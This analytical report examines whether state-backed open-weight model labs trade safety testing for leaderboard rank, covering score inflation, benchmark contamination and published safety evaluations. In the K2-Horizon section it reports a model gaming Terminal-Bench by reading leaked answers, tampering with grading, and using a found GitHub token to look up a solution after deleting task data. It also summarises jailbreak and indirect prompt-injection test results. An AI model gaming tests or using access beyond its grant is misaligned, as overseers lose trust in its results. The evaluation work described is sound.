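The delay may also have lowered the marginal risk of the release. By November, anyone who wanted to generate propaganda in English could download a much larger model from Abu Dhabi. GPT-SW3 may still have increased the risk of propaganda in Swedish. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 Model Guidelines and Use Policies* forbade such uses, but these rules are no easier to enforce than Meta's licence terms.

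### Apertus and the promised summer

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, developed Apertus on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer. Unlike the two Abu Dhabi labs, they announced a release period in advance. In July 2025, EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* said the model would be released in late summer. The three institutions released it on 2 September in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, according to their *Apertus* (2025).

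The release kept to its announced schedule, which is a moderately strong sign that rank did not set the date. The sign is not stronger because "late summer" leaves several weeks of room, and by July the researchers may already have had a fair idea of the scores. A conference affected the timing of the announcement, which came in the week that EPFL and ETH Zurich hosted a meeting of about 50 open-model groups in Geneva. The weights followed about two months later.

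The developers presented Apertus as transparent and compliant with the law. In EPFL's *Apertus*, Martin Jaggi, a professor there and a member of the steering committee, calls the model a blueprint for "a trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive AI model". Such a goal could delay a project, mostly in its early stages, because a lab has to decide which documents it may use before it trains on them. Lucie's team had a similar aim. According to *Lucie-7B* (2025), from the French public computing agency GENCI, the team used only documents with open access or open licences and filtered out those whose owners had opted out under European copyright rules. The Swiss labs met their planned date, so they had allowed for any time the legal work added.

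The goal did shape what the labs released. Nobody can check a promise of lawful training data without seeing the data, so the labs opened the whole development process to inspection. The goal probably also reduced their models' performance, which a lab that cared most about rank would not have accepted. Linagora attributed part of Lucie's weakness to having only open French data to train on, while larger companies had far more data.

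Legal compliance also doesn't make a model safe. A model that infringes no copyright can still explain how to attack a power station, so the Swiss labs' technical report, rather than their claims about the law, is the place to look for their safety work.

At the launch, Public AI, which runs Apertus for users abroad, boasted in *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) that Apertus was one of the most powerful multilingual models any public institution had released. Few public institutions release large models, so another was unlikely to overtake it soon. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released the next version, Apertus 1.5, almost eleven months later, on 24 July. They described a long-term plan for a sovereign alternative to commercial models, with regular updates over several years. This schedule seems closer to that of a public utility than that of a competitor.

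### Sarvam and the New Delhi summit

Of the five countries, India has the clearest political deadline. Sarvam AI is a private start-up, but it trained its two large models on GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission, a state programme worth 103.7 billion rupees, according to CiOL's *Sarvam launches open-weight AI models built for multilingual India*. The purpose was to serve Indian languages and depend less on foreign suppliers.

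Sarvam presented the models, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Outlook Business' *Sarvam, Gnani.AI launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI Summit* describes a launch by Gnani.AI, another start-up, on the same day. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) also covers BharatGen, which had announced a 17-billion-parameter model the day before. Three developers are unlikely to finish their models in the same two days by chance, so Sarvam almost certainly timed its unveiling for the summit.

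*Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that Sarvam only promised at the summit to release both models as open source. *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (Open Source For You, 2026) reports that the weights became available for download 16 days later, with the official rollout on 6 March. The summit therefore did not set the release date. If it had required open weights, Sarvam would have uploaded them for the occasion. South Korea's reporting dates had more influence on release timing, because Motif planned its final open release around one.

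The sixteen days between Sarvam's launch and its release of the weights are good for safety, at least in principle. The launch took place on a day that suited a politician, and the irreversible step of releasing the weights came later. The gap was long enough for a content-safety test and perhaps for a hurried dangerous-capability test, but Sarvam could equally have spent it on licences and documentation.

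Sarvam's promise to publish its weights may have weakened any tests that did take place. A company that has made such a promise at a summit can still change its mind after a bad result, but it then has to explain itself to the government that lent it the processors. This gives it an incentive to treat testing as a formality. Sarvam could have remained free to withhold the weights by showing the models but announcing the licence only after the tests.

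When Sarvam presented the models on 18 February, it compared the smaller one with Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, among others, and its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that the larger one beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the model's download page, Sarvam claims the best results for a model of its size across 22 Indian languages. Sarvam wanted to look strong beside its rivals, but it had gained that prestige before anyone could download the weights, so the comparisons cannot explain why it published them. Its stated wish for wide adoption is a better explanation.

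### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory releases its own models. It also worked with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, to develop a risk management framework for judging when a model is too dangerous. In July 2025 the laboratory applied the framework to a range of recent models.

The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger the laboratory considers intolerable. These thresholds divide models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be deployed routinely with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and development or deployment of those in the red zone should be halted.

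The testers place a model by considering where it will run, who might misuse it and what it can do. The same skill at writing attack code is more worrying in a system with internet access and anonymous users than in one that a few engineers use on a closed network.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication and for deception.

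These zones are hard to apply to open-weight models. Anyone can run a published model anywhere, so only its abilities can be assessed, and "controlled deployment" has no obvious meaning for a file that anyone can copy. The developer of an open-weight model in the yellow zone therefore faces a harder choice than the developer of a closed one. It can build in safeguards that users may remove, or it can withhold the weights. Concordia AI has since worked on the problem with the Chinese developer Z.AI, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) deals specifically with open-weight models.

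The lines would bear on the third link if they bound the laboratory's own releases. The laboratory describes the assessment as its current understanding of frontier risks and as a call for collective action. That description fits a survey, which can place other developers' models in zones without committing the laboratory to anything. Evidence of a binding rule would include a dated result for one of the laboratory's own models, finished before the upload, and a decision based on that result. A release that the laboratory delayed or cancelled because of a yellow result would be stronger evidence than the colour charts.

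The second assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), is dated 15 February. The laboratory made the cyberattack scenarios more complex, studied agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested countermeasures. It covered five areas and dropped biological and chemical risks and collusion between models. The new edition updates selected areas in more detail, so the laboratory may still be interested in the topics it left out. But biological misuse is one of the main worries about open weights, so the later report is less useful for judging whether a new model is safe to publish.

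Politics may have affected the date of the first one, a safety document. It appeared in the same month as the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* reports that scientists there called for red lines in a joint statement and that officials raised AI safety. Governments can evidently seek standing through caution as well as capability.

### Which explanation fits which case

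| Case | Public support | Stated goal | What fixed the date | Safety step before the weights | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie, France | Supercomputer time and a BPI France grant | Open models that know French culture | Weights: end of training. Chatbot: perhaps the project's start or the Paris summit | None on the model card | Chatbot closed after two days, weights stayed online |
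| GPT-SW3, Sweden | National AI centre and a state institute | Competitiveness and welfare in Swedish | Feedback from vetted users | Ten-month restricted trial, mostly of usefulness | Open to all since November 2023 |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Federal universities and supercomputer | Transparent, lawful, sovereign AI | A schedule announced in July 2025 | Legal checks on data, with safety tests a matter for the technical report | Version 1.5 in July 2026 |
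| Sarvam, India | GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission | Indian languages and less dependence on foreign AI | Unveiling: the summit. Weights: unexplained | Unknown, with 16 days available | Weights online since March 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China | Government-backed institute | For its framework, managing frontier risks | Unknown for its models | Thresholds exist, but not shown to bind its releases | Second assessment in February 2026 |

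None of the five release histories fits the view that leaderboard rank drives release. Sarvam comes nearest because it advertised its scores, but it did so before publishing the weights. The timing of its unveiling fits a political deadline very well. The timing of Lucie's chatbot may also fit one, though the evidence is circumstantial. GPT-SW3 and Apertus fit neither explanation, since the GPT-SW3 team waited for its users and the Apertus team kept to its own timetable. The Shanghai laboratory explains in its documents how it judges risk, but not why it releases a model when it does.

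These five cases are useful for contrast, but they differ too much to show how common any of these patterns is. Most of the labs were also unlikely to chase rank. Lucie, GPT-SW3 and Apertus served languages or principles that the general leaderboards did not measure, and none had a realistic chance at the top. Bisbee and colleagues' theory would predict little distortion in such cases. India and China, which had stronger contenders, have the thinnest records of testing. Most of the reasons given for release decisions come from the developers, who have every incentive to mention openness and no incentive to admit to a rush for first place.

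## Independent checks of the published scores

In the incentive model, a reward for rank reduces safety testing only if the lab first puts more effort into its score. The crowding-out argument would therefore fail for a lab that only ran the standard tests and published the results. Launch statements reveal little about whether a lab has put in that effort, but outsiders can rescore a test, search the training data for its questions, and examine how the lab set up its comparisons. They have run such checks on models from both Abu Dhabi labs and many from private companies.

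### One exam, three marking schemes

Soon after TII announced Falcon 40B's first place in 2023, people noticed that the Open LLM Leaderboard scored LLaMA, Meta's downloadable model, well below the figure in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard gave the largest LLaMA about 49 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the paper reported about 64 percent. Analytics India Magazine reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA, and that the researcher Yao Fu ran MMLU himself and found LLaMA ahead.

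Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the scoring code. A language model does not tick a box on an exam. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program has to turn those probabilities into an answer. Three programs were in use, and each did this differently:

- The original code, from the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. A model could score a point even if it would rather have written some other word.
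- Stanford's HELM code looked at what the model would actually write next, and gave no point unless that was the right letter.
- EleutherAI's code, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and its text.

| MMLU score (%) | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
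| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

On MMLU, Falcon beat LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points under EleutherAI's code but lost to it by 6.6 or 7.8 points under the other two versions, which also scored the smaller LLaMA-30B above Falcon. EleutherAI's code generally narrowed the differences between models. It gave GPT-NeoX, an older model, 33 percent, when guessing would earn 25. MMLU was one of four tests in the leaderboard's average, so using EleutherAI's code lowered LLaMA-65B's average by about 3.7 points and Falcon's by only 0.8.

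A user in a Hugging Face discussion claimed that a fault in how the software split text into tokens was lowering LLaMA's scores, and calculated that fixing it would put LLaMA-65B ahead of the instruction-tuned version of Falcon 40B. EleutherAI's volunteers rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face updated all the scores.

The dispute shows how little checking supported a claim of national importance. TII announced its first place four days after releasing the weights, based on a score that outsiders challenged within weeks. Nothing in the dispute suggests that TII had inflated its results. It did not write the leaderboard's code, and a member of the Falcon team helped Hugging Face investigate.

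Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, written after the launch of Falcon 180B, argues that developers harm themselves when they call a model unequivocally good because it has just narrowly taken first place. Specialists know that a small win means little, so a lab that wants to recruit researchers should be more careful with its claims than one that mainly wants to impress government ministers.

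### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Besides marking errors, which a lab doesn't control, published scores can reflect the lab's choice of which results to release. The best evidence of this selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard without an answer key. A visitor types a request and votes for the better of two replies from unnamed models. A statistical method then turns the votes into ratings, allowing for the strength of each opponent.

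*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the operators had let a few developers test many unreleased versions at once and publish only the best result. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose that each measured rating equals the true rating $\mu$ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the highest of $N$ ratings is then

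$$\mu + a_N\sigma,$$

where $a_N$ is about 0.85 for three versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. If the typical error is 5 rating points, the best of 27 identical versions will look about 10 points better than it is.

The operators, then called LMArena, fairly answered this part of the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, where they pointed out that the bias vanishes quickly because new users keep voting. But versions are seldom identical, and a developer with 27 of them can keep the one whose style voters like best. More votes will not remove that advantage, and LMArena did not think they should. According to The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if testing helped models suit millions of people's preferences.

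Llama 4 shows why this matters for open weights in particular. Meta entered a version it had customised to please human voters but published the weights of a different version, so anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank did not get the model that had earned it. Willison (2025) reproduces the statement by the leaderboard's operators that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised.

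Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more data from the site than others. They estimated that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. To test the effect of this data, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from the same kind of requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. ArenaHard is not the leaderboard itself, however, and LMArena disputed the size of the gain on the actual leaderboard.

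LMArena, now called Arena, also objected to Singh and colleagues' account of open models' share, which it puts at 40.9 percent. They count fully open models separately, at 8.9 percent, and adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer contests than its closed rivals. They disclosed this interest, and they submitted private versions of their own to measure the advantage of doing so.

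Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon gained the most from private testing, and none of them is a state-backed lab. The study is therefore strong evidence that developers will try to raise their rank when they can, but it provides no direct evidence about whether government prestige has the same effect as competition for customers.

LMArena promised to let every developer test several versions, and to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tried more than ten. Arena's later policy, dated 30 April 2026, goes further by requiring a developer that wants a score before launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also release the model publicly within two weeks of the score, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

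The two-week limit removes one abuse, but a lab that discovers a dangerous ability after its score appears must release the model on time or lose its place. This pressure to release is probably mild, because losing the place is temporary, a public online service seems to satisfy the rule without releasing weights, and a lab can finish its safety tests before it asks for a score.

### K2 Think's mathematics scores

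K2 Think is the clearest case of a state-backed lab overstating a result. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a 32-billion-parameter system that matched or surpassed two much larger open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, on hard mathematics. The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich responded the same month in *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. ETH Zurich was not wholly disinterested, since it had released its own public model, Apertus, one week before K2 Think. But anyone can check most of the post's argument against MBZUAI's own figures.

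The most serious charge was contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. MBZUAI had tested K2 Think on 173 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The SRI Lab searched the training data for similar text and found at least 87 of those problems. It also found about 22 percent of the programming problems that MBZUAI had used from another test, LiveCodeBench. A model that has trained on a problem may remember the solution, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can solve new ones.

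The Omni-MATH problems mattered more than any other part of the result. Cheng and colleagues combined four mathematics tests by dividing the total number of correct answers by the total number of questions. Three of the tests had 30 questions each, which gave the contaminated one a weight of

$$\frac{173}{30+30+30+173} \approx 66\%.$$

The SRI Lab's second complaint was that K2 Think was scored with outside help, while the rival models answered once and unaided. An outside language model first read each problem and wrote a plan. K2 Think then produced three answers, and an outside model compared them in pairs and kept the best. Cheng and colleagues do not name the outside model or give its size, so "32 billion parameters" describes only one part of the system that produced the score.

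They did publish K2 Think's scores without this help, so the comparison can be recalculated. The middle column below follows their method of counting every question equally, and the last column gives each of the four tests the same weight.

| Model | By question (%) | By test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with outside help | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think alone | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.8 | 74.0 |
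| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |

K2 Think's lead over GPT-OSS 120B was 0.8 points, or about two questions out of 263. Without the outside model, the lead disappears and K2 Think scores below Nemotron, which is the same size. Even with the outside model, K2 Think scores below both of the larger models when each test has equal weight. The headline claim depended on both the outside model and the heavy weighting of the contaminated test.

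The SRI Lab also found a problem with the rivals' scores. MBZUAI had run the GPT-OSS models at medium reasoning effort, although they have a higher setting meant for hard problems. In MBZUAI's comparison, K2 Think beat GPT-OSS 20B by more than 15 points. The SRI Lab then ran K2 Think alone, under the same conditions as other models, on a benchmark of recent competition questions. It judged K2 Think capable, but weaker than GPT-OSS 20B and much weaker than the 120B version. *MathArena*, the paper on that benchmark, explains that testing models as soon as a competition publishes its problems avoids contamination. The paper also reports strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, another of K2 Think's four tests, so rival models' scores on it may be inflated as well.

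Another error in the paper favours K2 Think, apparently by accident. The text describes K2 Think's 64 percent on LiveCodeBench as far better than GPT-OSS 20B's 42 percent, but the paper's table lists 73 percent for GPT-OSS 20B and 42 percent for the model on the next line.

The overstatement of K2 Think's performance most likely came from a team that wanted a striking result and did not look hard for reasons to doubt it. Every choice of method helped K2 Think, which is hard to attribute to chance. But a lab that meant to deceive would probably not have shown the outside model in a diagram, published the unaided scores and built the model from public datasets that critics could search. The SRI Lab could prove contamination only because MBZUAI was so open, whereas nobody has confirmed the overfitting allegation against Motif in South Korea.

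MBZUAI came closest to replying when it released K2 Think V2 in January 2026. The launch post does not mention the SRI Lab, but it addresses several of the complaints. MBZUAI says that, among other improvements since September, it removed test questions from its reinforcement-learning data, and it bases its claims partly on outside scoring by Artificial Analysis. It left the older model's scores on two tests out of one chart because it had run those tests under different settings. Similar care over settings would have avoided some of the criticism of the first release.

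### The K2-Horizon checks

By November 2026 the same lab was publishing evidence against its own scores. The technical report *K2-Horizon* describes a search of the training data for questions from 208 benchmarks. The software looked for any run of eight tokens that also occurred in a test question, extended each match as far as possible, and gave rare phrases more weight. The team then deleted every document whose similarity exceeded a set threshold, 88,625 in the main count. Most of the matches came from MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro, which many web pages and public datasets copy.

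At most 0.026 percent of the documents in any dataset were contaminated, but even a low rate matters because a single copy of a test can contaminate a model trained on trillions of tokens. The search also cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, and much of the training data is text generated by language models, which often paraphrase.

The team removed matches only for benchmarks on which it reported results in that part of its work. These include GPQA Diamond, for which it found no matches, but none of the other eight tests in AAII 4.1.1. Several of those eight involve carrying out a task on a computer, where the risk that the model will come across the answer while working is greater than the risk that it has already seen the question.

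The team looked for exploitation of the test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the largest K2-Horizon model made eight attempts at each of 89 tasks and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. An automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the record of each pass for whether the model had solved the task or exploited the test. It flagged 24 passes. In eight of them the model had read the expected answer in a file that the task's designers had left in plain text, and in two it had tampered with the grading. In one attempt the model deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used it to look up the official solution.

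Counting these passes as failures reduces the score from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. Terminal-Bench had a 16 percent weight in AAII 4.1.1, so the difference would be worth only about half an index point, but that is enough to change places in a close ranking. The lower score is not a fair basis for ranking K2-Horizon either, because most rivals' scores have had no such audit and the judge could have missed some cheating. The lab's decision to look for cheating suggests that it was not concerned only with rank.

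The pressure on the score now led to extra checking, but this improvement does not show that MBZUAI cares less about rank than it did in 2025. The public criticism of K2 Think may have made it more careful. Standards had also risen in the meantime, and the audit followed a method that Artificial Analysis had developed for its own tests.

### Why inflated scores do not show missing safety tests

The K2 Think and Llama 4 cases both suggest that the labs wanted to look good on the measured task. But chasing a score harms safety testing only if it uses up resources that testing needs, and much score inflation uses hardly any. Comparing three attempts with a rival's one takes no longer than a like-for-like comparison, apart from some computing. Leaving test questions in the training data is less work than removing them. In the incentive model, a lab can raise its score this way without raising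 its effort $t_1$, so nothing pushes $t_2$ down. A lab that can inflate its score with little effort might even have more time for other things.

For K2 Think, Cheng and colleagues tried more than 30 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and several ways of combining answers, most of which hardly helped. Meta must have put much more work into its 27 versions. A lab could in principle have spent that time on safety, but nobody has shown that the same people would have done the safety testing, or that they dropped any tests they had planned.

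The K2 Think paper fits poorly with the argument that the pursuit of rank crowds out safety testing. Alongside its inflated mathematics scores, the paper reports content-safety tests, in which K2 Think scored 0.47 out of 1 on refusing to assist with cyberattacks. The lab ran these tests and published the results even though they were unflattering. MBZUAI released the weights anyway, which raises doubts about whether the tests could have changed the decision, but that would be a failure to act on tests rather than a failure to run them.

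Even if labs with inflated scores turned out to publish less about safety, a third factor could explain the link. A small team in a hurry is likely to be careless about both its scores and its safety reporting, whether it is rushing because of a leaderboard, a summit or the end of a grant.

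## What model cards and technical reports say about safety

The K2 Think paper reported inflated mathematics scores alongside unflattering safety scores, so a lab's record on one is a poor guide to its record on the other. Evidence on the third link, whether a release displaces testing, has to come from what developers publish about their tests in model cards, the short documents that accompany a model's files, and technical reports, the long papers on how they built and tested the model.

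Six questions, applied to every document alike, allow a comparison:

- Did the developer run content-safety tests?
- Did it run dangerous-capability tests?
- Did it repeat any test after hostile fine-tuning, as a malicious user with the weights might do?
- Did anyone outside the lab test the model's safety?
- Does a written rule say when the lab would withhold the weights?
- Did the safety results exist before the weights went out?

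"Not found" means only that the item does not appear in the document; the lab may have done the work privately. The comparison covers four releases by one state-backed lab, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), and one model from a private company, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It excludes the Falcon, Korean and Apertus documents and the developers' own reports on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, so it is not evidence of how well those teams tested their models.

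### The K2 releases before K2-Horizon

Cheng and colleagues report four safety scores out of 1 on K2 Think's model card, with an average of 0.75. The model scored 0.89 for staying safe over a long conversation, 0.83 for refusing high-risk requests, 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. The card also forbids harmful use and makes users solely responsible for what they do with the model.

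IFM tested the next model much more widely. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model gave the desired response to 86.41 percent of 14,700 prompts from 72 safety datasets. Most of the poor results came from the model giving in to many kinds of jailbreak or refusing harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. It scored 0.11 on one dataset of such questions. The paper also reports that the model sometimes wrote a secret password in its visible reasoning while withholding it from the final answer.

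K2-V2 scored above 97 percent in the chemistry and biology categories of a test that measured whether the model responded safely to questions on these subjects. The test did not measure how much the model could contribute to weapons development if it answered harmful requests.

Alongside the finished *K2-V2* model, IFM published the base model, from before the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse requests. A user can download that version instead of training away the refusals. IFM warned on the model card that it was "not optimized for safety, moderation, or refusal behavior". A content-safety score for the finished model therefore describes only one of the files that people can download.

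K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, scored above 97 in three broad areas of safety. In the fourth, "Data & Infrastructure", it scored 83, and MBZUAI rated the risk "Critical" on the model card, noting that the model could handle sensitive personal information better. The risk may be less serious than the rating suggests, since 83 would have been a good score for the first K2 Think. If the university had the rating before the release, as its launch post implied, it published the weights anyway. The card contains no rule about what a "Critical" rating should lead to, and there is no sign that the result could have changed the decision to release.

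### K2-Horizon as a chatbot

The six K2-Horizon models came out on 3 September 2026, and their long report, *K2-Horizon*, followed on 16 November. Its safety chapter covers the models both as chatbots and as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

For the chat tests, IFM took 88 English tasks from 65 published datasets and drew up to 200 prompts from each task. Every model answered the same 16,458 prompts once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged each answer by first identifying any harmful content in it and then comparing that content with the request. This order matters because a careless judge can pass a dangerous answer that opens with a disclaimer, or fail a refusal because the question was alarming.

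IFM ran the same tests on its K2-V2 and on two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 on refusing openly harmful requests, the best result among the three models newer than K2-V2. It did worse than Kimi K3 on bias, on cybersecurity and privacy, and on answering harmless questions, but better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash overall.

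The comparison with K2-V2 is more revealing. One task made K2-V2 reason past its length limit, which left 87 that both models completed. On these, K2-Horizon averaged 0.900 and K2-V2 averaged 0.901, so the two look equally safe. They behave quite differently, though:

| Area | Tasks in full set | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 20 | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 9 | 0.911 | 0.828 |
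| Answering harmless questions | 10 | 0.637 | 0.800 |

If each area's score is a plain average of its tasks, K2-Horizon gained about $10 \times 0.163 = 1.6$ points on harmless questions and lost about $20 \times 0.049 + 9 \times 0.083 = 1.7$ points on jailbreaks and cybersecurity, which roughly explains the tie. The average treats an unhelpful refusal and a dangerous answer as equally bad. K2-Horizon's gap from a perfect score was about two and a half times as large as its predecessor's on jailbreaks, and nearly twice as large on cybersecurity.

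A lab that wanted to please users and rank well could have made this trade on purpose, since leaderboards don't reward refusals and users dislike needless ones. But K2-V2 refused far too much, and a lab with no interest in rank would also have wanted to fix that. The weaker resistance to jailbreaks also matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because an attacker with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. It still affects companies that run K2-Horizon as a public service.

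IFM lists the models' remaining weaknesses. The largest model still refused about half of the difficult but harmless questions in two datasets. It scored 0.705 on resisting instructions planted in its prompt, 0.735 on protecting a secret and 0.760 on refusing to help with cyberattacks. Cyberattacks produced more harmful answers than any other area. Because the weaknesses were about as bad in the large models as in the small ones, IFM blamed its training recipe. If IFM is right, one change to the recipe could improve all six models.

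Four further tests concerned the United Arab Emirates. In one, the model had to refuse hostile requests about Emirati organisations and people, including government bodies and members of the royal families. K2-Horizon refused 99.5 percent of them. The two Chinese models refused 96 percent, perhaps because they lacked the local knowledge to recognise some of the requests as harmful. Refusal rates don't show how much the refusals protect the public and how much they protect officials. In another test, on controversial Emirati questions that called for a balanced answer, K2-Horizon declined to answer only 12 percent, while K2-V2 declined 29.5 percent. A state-backed lab can evidently put effort into safety tests that leaderboards leave out, at least when the tests concern its own country.

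### K2-Horizon as an agent

The agent tests matter more, because MBZUAI promoted K2-Horizon mainly for agent work. IFM gave each model the same tools and 311 tasks in sealed test environments. Of the tasks, 57 were harmless and 254 were malicious. In 194 of the malicious tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In 40, the user made an innocent request, but a web page or file contained hidden instructions to do harm, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The other 20 led up to the harm over several steps.

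Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, read the full record of most attempts and graded the harm from 0 to 3. A grade of 2 or 3 meant the tested model had given usable help. People graded the 20 multi-step tasks. The table converts IFM's percentages back into task counts and adds Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

| Malicious tasks that got no usable help | K2-Horizon | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
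| Open requests (194) | 128 | 127 | 145 | 150 |
| Hidden instructions (40) | 15 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Multi-step tasks (20) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| All (254) | 148 | 149 | 166 | 182 |

K2-Horizon gave usable help in 106 of 254 malicious tasks. When the harmful instructions were hidden in a page or file, it fully refused in only 1 of 40 cases. It performed best when the request was openly worded as an attack and worst when the harm lay in the action itself. For example, it refused 30 percent of direct requests to do damage through the computer's files, while GLM-5.2 refused 85 percent. IFM calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to the wording of an attack but not to the meaning of its own actions.

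Each model attempted each task once, so some of the differences are luck. If the tasks are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between K2-Horizon and Kimi K3 is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.583 \times 0.417}{254} + \frac{0.654 \times 0.346}{254}} \approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 percentage points. Kimi K3's lead of 7 points is well within two standard errors, so it may be chance. GLM-5.2's lead of 13 points is probably real, and caution does not explain it away, because GLM-5.2 refused only one of the 57 harmless tasks.

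A model can also get a low harm score because it is too weak to complete the task. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon gave no usable help in 59.1 percent of malicious tasks, about the same as the largest model. But it completed only 66.7 percent of the harmless tasks, compared with 86.0 percent for the largest model, so it probably failed some of the malicious tasks because it wasn't capable enough. Agent tests in general have this weakness, so a later model may look less safe only because it is more capable.

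The agent tests come closer to a dangerous-capability test than anything in the earlier K2 documents, because the model has to carry out the harm. They still don't measure how much an attacker gains over using existing tools, and IFM excluded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from both sets of tests. For the chat tests, IFM also assumed that the attacker was an ordinary chat user with no special access, which is sensible for a website but describes the weakest attacker that downloadable weights could face.

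### The ten weeks between the weights and the results

Two model cards from the day after the release contain no safety results. IFM's card for *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, a compressed version of the largest model, lists 18 rows of capability scores. The first ten rows follow the categories of the AAII and cover all nine of its tests, although MBZUAI's launch statement named no leaderboard. IFM's card for *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* lists eight capability scores. Both cards are for repackaged versions, and the main cards may have contained more. MBZUAI's launch statement does not mention safety testing.

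The absence of safety results on a model card is weak evidence that IFM tested the K2-Horizon models for safety only after releasing them. IFM's card for *K2-V2-Instruct* also gave only capability scores and sent readers to the technical report, which did contain a safety chapter. IFM also published the K2-Horizon training data late, although it needed that data to train the models.

The evidence in the November report is mixed. IFM describes a safety check as the last stage of developing a model, after preparing it to run efficiently. IFM had also tested GLM-5.2 in an earlier edition of the agent benchmark, so it had the tasks and software ready before it tested K2-Horizon. At least one speed comparison in the report uses data from 30 August, four days before the release, so some of the work behind the report was done before November.

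On the other hand, someone at IFM consulted the agent software's documentation on 21 September, more than two weeks after the release. That could have been for the tests or just for the bibliography. Changes to some of the models are a better clue. The card for IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* described the September weights as the first stage of final training, with the final version still to come. The November report also takes some capability scores for the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models from later checkpoints, and it does not specify which checkpoints went through the safety tests. The November safety scores for three of the six models may therefore come from different weights than the ones people downloaded in September.

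IFM may have finished all its tests by 3 September and taken ten weeks to write them up. It may have tested only the largest model by that date and the others later, or tested them all later. Dated logs of the safety runs would show which happened, and would be a small addition to the training logs IFM already publishes.

IFM concluded that its results did not support letting any of the six models work unattended or with broad authority, especially on material from untrusted sources. It advised having a human check important actions and tightly limiting access to files and code. Whenever the testing took place, the late publication left companies without this advice for 74 days after MBZUAI launched the largest model as "enterprise-ready", although a paragraph on the September card would have been enough to warn them.

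The delay is at most weak evidence for the third link, because IFM had no contest deadline and no published plan shows that it had meant to finish the tests earlier.

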